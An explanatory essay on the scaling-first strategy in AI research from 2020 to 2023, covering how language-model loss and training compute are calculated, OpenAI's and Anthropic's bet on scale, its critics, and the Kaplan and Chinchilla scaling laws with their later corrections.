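# The scaling-first strategy in AI research, 2020 to 2023: computing power, algorithmic efficiency and human feedback

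## What was scaled, and the argument for scaling first

Language models are programs that generate text by predicting it. Between 2020 and 2023 a few AI laboratories, first OpenAI and then Anthropic, put most of their money and staff behind the idea that these models would grow more capable mainly if developers trained them with much more computing power and text. Engineers would meanwhile look for ways to get more out of each unit of computing power, and would tune the finished models on human judgements until people found them worth paying for. This policy, the scaling-first strategy, produced GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. It was based on measurements, a conjecture about where intelligence comes from, and a business plan. Many people accepted the measurements but rejected the conjecture and the business plan.

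### How a language model learns

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary. Suppose "chocolate" gets 20%. The penalty for that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.2, about 1.6. At 2% the penalty would have been 3.9, and at 100% it would have been zero. The average penalty over the T tokens of a text is the loss:

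$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here x_t is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to it based on the tokens before it. Researchers also call this loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and a lower value is better.

The model computes the probabilities through a long chain of arithmetic, and the adjustable numbers in it are called parameters. The parameters, of which GPT-3 had 175 billion, start out random. As Greene (2026) describes in *Compression and Intelligence*, the training software runs a sequence of real text through the model, computes the loss, works backward to find which way each parameter should move, and moves them all slightly so that the real text becomes more likely. It then repeats this with more text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer at every position, so almost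 any writing can serve as training material.

If the loss is calculated with base-2 logarithms, it is also the average number of bits per token needed to store the text losslessly using the model. A better predictor can therefore compress text into a smaller file. *tufazip* (He, 2026) compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia into about 105 million, including the decoder, using a network of 163 million parameters that keeps learning as it works through the file. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still describes the field in these terms, saying that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from "training a compressor (or, equivalently, predictor)" on a very large body of data.

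Training compute is the amount of arithmetic in a training run, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. OpenAI explained how it counted them in an appendix to *AI and compute* (2018). In the forward calculation, each connection in a network requires two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward calculation requires about twice as many, so the total is about six operations per connection for each training example. In a language model, nearly every parameter is used this way once per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND FLOP.

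GPT-3 provides a check on the estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020), gives the model's training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, so the total is about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing that by six times GPT-3's 175 billion parameters gives about 300 billion training tokens.

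All of this is pretraining, which produces a base model that can continue a text but often fails to follow instructions. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards, including training on human feedback, which shifts it toward answers people prefer. According to Raschka, a model gains its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training gives it access to that knowledge. From 2020 to 2023, pretraining used far more compute than post-training, and "scaling" nearly always meant scaling pretraining.

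That balance has since shifted, and then partly shifted back. OpenAI's recently published losses show little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that the company's progress then came almost entirely from post-training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress in pretraining has sped up since early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025.

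### Where the bet came from

OpenAI's 2018 study estimated the training compute of the largest runs since 2012, from AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The amount had doubled every 3.4 months and had grown more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years, would have given a factor of seven. Better chips explained part of the difference. The larger part, according to OpenAI, was that researchers kept finding ways to run more chips in parallel and that somebody kept paying for them. The biggest runs of the day used hardware worth a few million dollars, in a world that spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so money would not stop the trend soon. (With data up to mid-2021 the doubling time since 2012 comes out nearer six months, which is still about four times faster than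 Moore's law.)

Some readers took the trend as a sign that very capable AI was near. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, accepted the numbers but pointed out that they support the opposite conclusion about as well. If the progress of 2012 to 2018 took 300,000 times more compute, then progress requires more compute than it had seemed to, and no budget grows tenfold a year for long. The trend measures only the compute that went into AI, and in 2018 hardly anyone knew how much each further tenfold increase would improve AI.

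GPT-2 gave partial evidence for scaling in language. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presents it as a direct scale-up of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters (1.5 billion) and more than ten times the data (text from 8 million web pages). GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word, yet it could translate, summarise and answer questions to a limited extent. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, it scored 63%, compared with a previous best of 59% and more than 95% for people. These results were modest, and OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-2 trailed specialised systems by a wide margin on translation and summarisation. OpenAI's inference mattered more than the results themselves. It reasoned that because these tasks are part of predicting text in general, more compute and data should keep improving the model's performance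 on them.

A month later OpenAI, until then a nonprofit funded by donations, changed its legal form to pay for that. OpenAI (2019) said that it had decided to scale much faster than planned, because the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. Many rival laboratories belonged to companies with huge cloud businesses and so avoided paying market rates for server time (Fortune, 2019). Elon Musk, the biggest early donor, had also cut back. The new "capped-profit" company could take investors' money and return up to 100 times the stake to its first backers, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit that controlled it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably"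 (Vanian, 2019). The business has since dropped the cap and is now a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which OpenAI says a foundation continues to control.

At the time of the 2019 announcement, OpenAI believed it could do the most good by "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and it put off deciding how to earn a return until after it had built safe, human-level AI. OpenAI therefore had a plan to scale before it planned to sell products in order to keep scaling.

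Two days after that announcement, Rich Sutton (2019) made the best-known historical argument for the bet in *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), starts from the falling price of computation. He argues that researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will never grow, in which case the way to improve a program is to build in what people know. This approach helps at first and is satisfying, but it then stalls, and general methods that can use more computation overtake it. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning.

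The evidence consists of four case histories. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, beginning with a competition in the 1970s. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

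Sutton's essay is weaker support for the scaling-first strategy than its fame suggests. He picks four successes with hindsight and leaves out the general methods that used a lot of computation and failed. A chess or Go program can generate endless games to learn from, but nothing comparable existed for language in 2019. Language models also fit his argument awkwardly, because he wants systems that can discover as people do, rather than systems that contain what people have discovered, and a language model learns from what people have written. Even if the essay is entirely right, it shows only that methods that use more computation deserve favour. Showing whether next-token prediction is such a method, and how far it goes, requires other evidence.

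### A law, a hypothesis and a policy

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates loss to parameters, data or training compute. Researchers at OpenAI published the best-known scaling laws for language models in January 2020. These laws predict how well a larger model will guess the next token, but not whether it can write a working program or pass an exam.

Gwern distinguished two forms of the scaling hypothesis in an essay written in the months after GPT-3 appeared. In the strong form, once researchers have a network design that can be scaled up, they can simply train larger and larger versions, and increasingly sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak form, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, reaching general intelligence still requires researchers to find the right algorithms piece by piece, as if rebuilding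 the brain one module at a time, and each piece then works better when made larger.

Gwern argues that learning to predict text can lead to something like understanding, and supports this by describing what a model learns as its loss falls. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common lowers it to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Associations between words bring it below 3, and at around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. Further gains are tiny but require deeper knowledge. A model that always picks the right pronoun for a woman named Janelle improves its average by less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses at random. People achieve about 0.7 bits on the same task. The gap between a model and that figure has to include errors such as treating a dead character as alive or predicting that ice cream will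 melt in a freezer. Simple tricks no longer help at this stage, so further improvement has to come from something closer to reasoning.

The essay also suggests why size helps. A network given only a few sums will memorise them, because that is simpler than learning to add. Internet text contains far too many sums to memorise. A large enough network with enough data learns to add instead, because that is the more compact solution.

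Gwern had not found this argument convincing on its own. It shows that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but not that anyone could reach such a loss with existing text and computers. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it picked up new tasks from a few examples in its input, which GPT-2 barely did. Gwern estimated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what another cut of 30% might bring. But this comparison mixes units, since the 3.3 is in bits and the 1.73 comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. In the second unit, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the fall is nearer a quarter. If anything, this helps the case for scaling, because it means the same new abilities came with a smaller improvement in prediction.

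Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, also distinguish a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis, but they define them differently. In their weak version, error falls as a power law of compute, which is just a scaling law. In their strong version, new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. They judge that evidence could refute the weak version but not the strong one, because the strong one doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. The complaint still applied in November 2026, when OpenAI published its losses and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which level.

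The scaling-first strategy is to spend most of a laboratory's resources on larger training runs and on whatever makes them possible. This strategy doesn't follow from a scaling law. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, for example, the blogger nost (2021) accepts that loss will keep falling with more compute and data, that it might fall until only the true randomness of text remains, and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities. But nost doubts that models will get smarter fast enough to matter. If the interesting abilities appear only with the last small reductions in loss, a developer might need to scale up by a hundred more orders of magnitude to reach them. On this view, larger models would mostly do more reliably what small ones already did, and anyone who believed that would have had little reason to spend a laboratory's whole budget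 on size. Later models have disproved the post's forecast that they would be no smarter than GPT-3, and nost no longer fully endorsed the post by the time it was published, but falling loss still doesn't guarantee that the interesting abilities will arrive soon enough to justify the strategy.

Someone could also believe the hypothesis but oppose the strategy because they think powerful AI is dangerous. A laboratory, meanwhile, could adopt the strategy while doubting the hypothesis. Gwern observes that OpenAI had no chance of beating DeepMind with DeepMind's own approach, because it had neither DeepMind's headcount nor Google's money. OpenAI had little to lose by trying a long shot that its richer rival was ignoring.

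### The argument in numbered premises

Put together from the writings of its supporters, the case for scaling first runs as follows.

1. Loss falls predictably as training compute grows.
2. Lower loss brings useful abilities.
3. Developers can increase compute and data many-fold for years to come.
4. Better algorithms multiply what a given amount of compute buys.
5. Human feedback turns models into products, and the revenue from these pays for the growth in premise 3.

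Therefore a laboratory that wants capable models should put scale first. Laboratories that worried about the dangers of AI added one more premise, to explain why they should take part:

6. A careful developer does more good at the frontier of AI than away from it.

Together, premises 1 and 2 imply that adding compute makes models more capable. Premise 1 is the best measured of the six, and the argument depends most on premise 2. Without premise 2, the laboratory would only have a model that compresses data very well.

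Premise 3 looked safe in 2020 because training costs were still low. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million and guessed that $10 million to $100 million would pay for models with trillions of parameters. In 2023 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the US Senate that training a frontier model cost far less than the Hubble telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. Anthropic expected the compute used in the largest training runs to rise about a thousandfold in five years.

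Premise 4 can support arguments both for and against scaling first. If better algorithms multiply the value of compute, a laboratory with a large computer gains from every improvement. But if the multiplier is big enough, the money might be better spent on researchers looking for better algorithms, which is roughly what DeepMind believed.

Premise 5 completes a cycle in which scaled-up models bring in the money for more scaling. Gwern had already described OpenAI's plan in 2020 as a "virtuous cycle" of this kind, but that version relied on impressing investors. Human feedback made it possible to rely on customers as well.

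Even if premises 1 to 5 are all true, the conclusion "Put scale first" also assumes that a laboratory would achieve less by spending the same money on another approach. Supporters seldom argued for this separately. They pointed to the record of the alternatives, and Sutton's four histories are more relevant here than any scaling law.

Premise 6 is about doing good rather than building capable models, and the other premises make it urgent. If scaling didn't work, a safety researcher would lose little by staying away from it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from the belief that AI may have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and from a lack of confidence that this will go well. Kaplan said that a major reason the company exists is its belief that safety research has to be done on frontier systems. That belief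 supports giving some careful people access to the best models, but a further argument is needed to justify a company that trains such models itself and competes to sell them.

### Who held it, and what others bet on

In 2020 few people believed in scaling. Gwern names Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei at OpenAI as believers. Sutskever said that the ideas behind large neural networks had existed for years, but that the field had lacked data, compute and the conviction that combining them would work. Amodei and several colleagues later left to found Anthropic. According to Anthropic, some of its founders noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter, and guessed that the total budget for training compute might be the most important ingredient. In 2019 they made this guess precise by developing scaling laws, and then, partly because of these results, led the work on GPT-3.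 By 2023 Anthropic was calling rapid progress "a predictable consequence of the exponential increase in computation".

Most of the field took longer to accept the argument for scaling. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) reports that critics scoffed at GPT-3 as wasteful because it was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 but made only moderate gains on benchmarks. Five months after its release, no other laboratory had published a comparable model of even a tenth its size. Opinion changed considerably over the next two years. In May 2022, Nando de Freitas, a researcher at DeepMind, declared, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

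Until then, DeepMind had been the leading lab pursuing a rival strategy. It also wanted large computers, but as "a more powerful tool with which to hunt for the right algorithms", in a phrase that Gwern quotes. Its researchers treated abilities such as memory, exploration and planning as separate problems, borrowed ideas from neuroscience, and scaled up a method once it had solved a hard problem, as with AlphaZero.

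Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wanted a new architecture. He agreed with the scalers that machines should learn mostly by prediction, without labels, but disagreed about what they should predict. In his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed a system that learns how the world behaves from video and other sensory data, predicts abstract features of what comes next instead of every detail, and uses those predictions to plan.

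François Chollet, then at Google, objected to this measure. In He's summary, Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows, plus a little experience, into new skills. By that standard, a model that needs hundreds of billions of tokens can be very skilled without being very intelligent, and lowering its loss with more tokens doesn't obviously make it more intelligent.

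In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued for hybrid systems that join neural networks to explicit symbols, stored knowledge and reasoning mechanisms, because networks alone were unreliable outside the range of their training data. He has kept to this view. In February 2025, he wrote in Fortune that about half a trillion dollars had been invested in the scaling hypothesis, which he called a premise that had always been unlikely to succeed.

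Embodied learning had the longest history. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued since the 1980s that intelligence comes from a body's interaction with the physical world, which a robot can sense directly instead of storing a description of it. Brooks also replied to Sutton within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019). The networks that succeeded in computer vision rely on convolution, a design into which engineers built the fact that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. Brooks took this to mean that human knowledge had moved into the network's design, and that Sutton had overlooked it there. Sutton's essay does mention convolution, as one of the few notions that modern vision systems still use.

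## How a model's error falls as computing power grows

Premise 1, that loss falls predictably as training compute grows, comes from measurements that OpenAI published in January 2020 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text and recorded how well each one predicted text it had not seen. The losses fell along curves regular enough to fit with one-line formulas, which laboratories used to decide how large to make their next models. The premise has held up well, but the advice about model size was wrong, and researchers took four years to work out why.

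### The 2020 measurements

The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion. These counts leave out the embeddings, a table that stores a list of numbers for each token. The training text came from web pages linked on Reddit and ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Nearly all the models were transformers, the network design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3.

A transformer of a given size can have many thin layers or a few wide ones, and Kaplan and colleagues found that the choice made little difference. The ratio of width to depth could change by a factor of 40 with a slight effect on the loss. A model with 6 wide layers reached a loss within 3% of that of the 48-layer design OpenAI had used for GPT-2. If shape hardly matters, researchers can put their effort into size instead of searching for a better shape. The type of network did matter. LSTMs, an older design, matched transformers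 on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a good prediction depends on remembering more.

Loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}\qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}\qquad L(C)=\left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

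N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, assuming the developer divides it well between parameters and tokens. The large constants depend on how the software splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how fast the loss falls.

To calculate compute, OpenAI used the estimate of six operations per parameter per token:

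$$C\approx 6ND$$

This estimate leaves out the computation a transformer uses to compare the tokens of a passage with one another, which is small unless the passages are very long. DeepMind later made a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and its results never differed from the estimate by more than about 10%.

The exponents look tiny, and the table translates them into more familiar terms.

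| Quantity increased | Exponent | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 0.84 of the old loss | about 9,000-fold |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 0.80 | about 1,500-fold |
| Training compute | 0.050 | 0.89 | about 1,000,000-fold |

The last figure follows from 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, just over a million. Compute has the smallest exponent because added compute has to cover both more parameters and more tokens.

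On a chart with logarithmic axes, loss falls in a straight line as compute grows, and OpenAI saw no sign of the line bending at the upper end. A supporter of scaling could expect steady progress, with every tenfold increase in compute removing another 11% of the loss. A sceptic could object that each step costs far more than the one before. If a $1 million training run gave a loss of 3.0, a $10 million run would give 2.67, a $100 million run 2.38 and a $1 billion run 2.12. The last step costs a hundred times as much as the first but lowers the loss by 0.26 instead of 0.33. Both accept the formula, so more measurements of loss would not settle their disagreement. They disagree about what a fall of 0.26 is worth, which is a question about premise 2.

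### Bigger models or more text

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text, because 6ND can't exceed the budget. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each token and so reach a given loss with less text, and they wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They concluded that the best use of a budget is to train a very large model and stop early, while its loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. The best model size grew as C^0.73. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

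The advice was also practical, because a laboratory with enough chips could train a much larger model without waiting much longer. Nearly all the extra text could go into larger batches, the groups of passages that a model processes between updates to its parameters, and many chips can share a batch.

Other laboratories followed OpenAI. Over the next two years the largest models tripled in size, while the amount of training text stayed near 300 billion tokens.

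| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The last row comes from DeepMind, which was at first the main rival to the scaling approach. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best way to split computing power between model size and training data.

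Their first method took models of fixed sizes, trained each for four different lengths of time, and looked up which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The second fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. If a model is too small for its budget, it can't absorb all the text it reads, and if it is too large, the compute runs out before it has read enough. The losses for each budget therefore form a valley, with the best size at the bottom. In the third method, they fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

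$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text.

The best split follows from this formula with a little calculus. Since the budget fixes D at C/(6N), the loss depends on N alone:

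$$L(N)=E+AN^{-\alpha}+B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

A larger N shrinks the first penalty and increases the second. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero, which gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At that point, adding 1% to the parameters lowers the loss by exactly as much as adding 1% to the tokens, so a developer has no reason to trade one for the other. Solving for N and D gives

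$$N_{\text{opt}}=G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}},\qquad D_{\text{opt}}=\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}},\qquad G=\left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens should both grow as the square root of compute. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for parameters, far below OpenAI's 0.73. With a hundred times the compute, a developer should make the model about ten times larger and train it on about ten times as much text.

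Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla on the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It did better than Gopher in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tests for language models, it averaged 65.1%, compared with 54.4% for Gopher. Because it was smaller, it also needed much less computing power to run.

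Other factors may have affected the comparison. DeepMind also switched to a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and slightly changed how it split text into tokens. Training on four times as much text also makes it more likely that some of the test questions were in the training data. But a smaller experiment gave a similar result. For 10^21 FLOP of training, OpenAI's formula gave a model size of about 4.7 billion parameters, while DeepMind's first method gave about 2.9 billion. When DeepMind trained models of roughly these sizes, the smaller one had the lower final loss.

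GPT-3, which took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP to train, shows how much the advice changed. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N, and the training compute is 120N². Setting this equal to 3.15 × 10^23 gives about 51 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. With the same compute, OpenAI could have trained a model less than a third of GPT-3's size on more than three times as many tokens.

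DeepMind's formula also changes how much compute progress appears to require. OpenAI's power laws have no floor, so they imply that enough compute would bring the loss to zero. DeepMind's formula has a floor of about 1.7, so a loss of 3.0 could never be halved. Developers can reduce only the part above the floor. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) calculate that this part falls as compute to the power 0.155 to 0.178, depending on whose constants they use. Ten times the compute then removes about a third of it, and halving it takes 50 to 90 times the compute, rather than the million times that OpenAI's law implies for halving the whole loss. The underlying curve has hardly changed. When Pearce and Song generated losses from DeepMind's formula for models as small as OpenAI's and fitted a power law without a floor, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069,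 close to the 0.057 that OpenAI had found before adjusting for batch size.

### Why OpenAI's split was wrong

DeepMind blamed OpenAI's schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers usually raise the rate during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until the run ends. OpenAI had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for nearly all its models. In a run that stopped much earlier, the rate would still have been high at the end, and the loss would have been worse than with a schedule that matched the run's length. Hoffmann and colleagues thought that this had made short runs look less effective than they could be and pushed OpenAI's estimate toward large models.

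Better-matched schedules do lower the loss, but they turn out to have little effect on the best split. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced OpenAI's result and then removed its suspected flaws one at a time, using more than 900 training runs on two collections of text. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that OpenAI had found in its raw data. (The published 0.73 came from a later correction for batch size.)

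| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's procedure, reproduced | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Also counting the arithmetic of the last layer | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the schedule to the length of the run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size, learning rate and optimiser for each size, with no gradual lowering of the rate | 0.50 to 0.52 |

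Counting the last layer made the biggest difference. This layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and OpenAI had excluded its arithmetic along with the embeddings. That left out about 10% of the computation in the experiment's larger models, but about 90% in the smallest. The small models therefore seemed far smaller and seemed to need far less computation than they did, which exaggerated how quickly the best model size grew with compute.

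The warm-up distorted the results for small models as well. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size, and many small models would ideally have finished training before then, so they needed extra text to get past it. This problem disappeared at larger computing budgets, which made the best amount of text seem to grow slowly as budgets increased and the best model size seem to grow quickly.

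Pearce and Song found much of the answer by simulation. They started from DeepMind's formula, subtracted the embeddings from the parameter counts, and simulated 20 models covering OpenAI's range of sizes, which gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models as a check. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The omission matters only at small sizes, because the embeddings grow in proportion to a network's width while the rest of the network grows roughly with the cube of the width. Above a few hundred million parameters, the two ways of counting nearly agree.

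OpenAI had left out the embeddings because without them models of different depths fell on a single line. In the reproduction by Porian and colleagues, the flawed procedure fitted its own data as closely as the corrected one did, with an R² of at least 0.997 in both cases (1 would be a perfect fit). A researcher who checked only the fit could not have known that the line had the wrong slope.

### Checking the Chinchilla formula

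DeepMind's paper had an error of its own. Its third method implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but its other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, had about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, could not get the original data, so they recovered the results of 245 training runs from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. They then fitted the formula again, leaving out five outliers:

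$$L(N,D)=1.817+\frac{482}{N^{0.348}}+\frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

DeepMind had reported a floor of 1.69 and exponents of 0.34 and 0.28. One of its lead authors confirmed that the fitting software had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers made it stop before it had found the best fit. The same mistake explained why DeepMind had reported margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added a further error, inflating the penalty for limited text by about 13% for a typical dataset.

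The new constants bring the third method into line with the others. For GPT-3's budget, DeepMind's original constants give a best size of about 31 billion parameters, and the corrected ones give 53 billion, close to the 51 billion from the simple ratio. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.01 for GPT-3 as trained and 1.99 for a model with the best split between size and training data. The loss changes little around the best split, so a developer can miss it by a wide margin and still get most of the benefit. GPT-3 wasted more computing power after training, because every use meant running a model about three times bigger than necessary.

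Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found another problem in DeepMind's list of models. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, they recalculated each model's parameter count from its published dimensions, and all 50 results differed from the listed counts, by as much as 15.2%. They ran the fit again with three versions of the counts, and each time the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20. They then introduced larger errors on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the ratio but kept it constant as compute grew, while adding or subtracting the same number made the ratio rise or fall with compute. Leaving out embeddings is roughly like subtracting the same number from every count, because it removes a much larger share of a small model's parameters than of a large one's.

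The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb. Besiroglu and colleagues found that for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, the data are compatible with anything from 4 to 40. At 10^26 FLOP, a ratio of 4 gives a model of 2 trillion parameters, and a ratio of 40 gives one of about 650 billion. The best ratio may also depend on the training text. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that with better text, it is best to train a larger model on fewer tokens, though Porian and colleagues suspect that in at least one case the cause was repeated text in the training data. The calculation also leaves out the computing power needed to run a model after training, so a company that expects many users has good reason to choose a smaller model and train it for longer.

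### Why loss follows a power law

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for any of their formulas, and that without one it was hard to tell when to trust them. Researchers have since explained part of the pattern.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict how fast loss falls with more text by measuring the text itself. A token is often related to others far back in the passage, but the relation weakens with distance n, roughly as n^−β. (This β is not the one in DeepMind's formula.) In a small training set, a model can't tell a weak long-distance relation from a coincidence. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens D, so a larger training set lets the model make use of words further back, up to a distance that grows as D^(1/(2β)). Seeing further back makes the next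 token easier to guess, with diminishing returns, and the remaining uncertainty approaches its floor as n^−γ. Combining the two gives

$$L-E\;\propto\;D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

Both exponents describe the language, and the prediction has no adjustable constants. It closely matched the losses of two kinds of transformer trained on short children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. The theory assumes that a network quickly learns everything useful within the range of text it can use. This assumption seems to hold for these transformers but probably fails for simpler methods. The theory doesn't yet explain the exponents for model size or compute, which the scaling-first strategy relied on most.

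Language is full of power laws, but loss can follow a power law even when the training data contains none. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) showed this in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. They built a random network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links, generated random paths across it, and trained small transformers to predict the next point. Neither the network nor the paths contain any power laws, yet the loss fell as a power law in both parameters and data. The statistics of language may still determine how steep the curve is for text, while power laws arise more generally when networks learn to predict sequences.

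This result weakens the argument, sometimes made by supporters of scaling, that smooth curves are a sign that models are learning something deep. Predicting a random walk takes only a table of which points are linked, not understanding, yet its curve is just as smooth. Barkeshli and colleagues also reproduced several of the main scaling results for real text, using transformers with just two layers that saw 100 tokens at a time.

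### How far the curve can be trusted

Researchers have successfully extended these curves to larger budgets. Porian and colleagues fitted theirs to small runs, then trained one model with about three times the largest budget they had used, and its loss fell on the predicted trend. The curves from their less carefully tuned set-ups extrapolated poorly. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with nearly 200 times the largest budget in its second method, which was 3 × 10^21 FLOP. This test reached much further but was less exact, because it showed that the smaller model was better without checking a predicted loss. OpenAI later predicted the loss itself for GPT-4.

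Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their 2020 formulas would eventually contradict each other. If developers increased the training text as slowly as the paper advised, the formula for compute would at some point predict a lower loss than the formula for data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one formula had to fail by then. That was far beyond OpenAI's experiments, but GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days only a few months later, which was already within the margin of error. The paper suggested that the contradiction might mark the point where a model had learned everything it could from text. In hindsight, it looks more like a sign that Kaplan and colleagues had recommended too little text.

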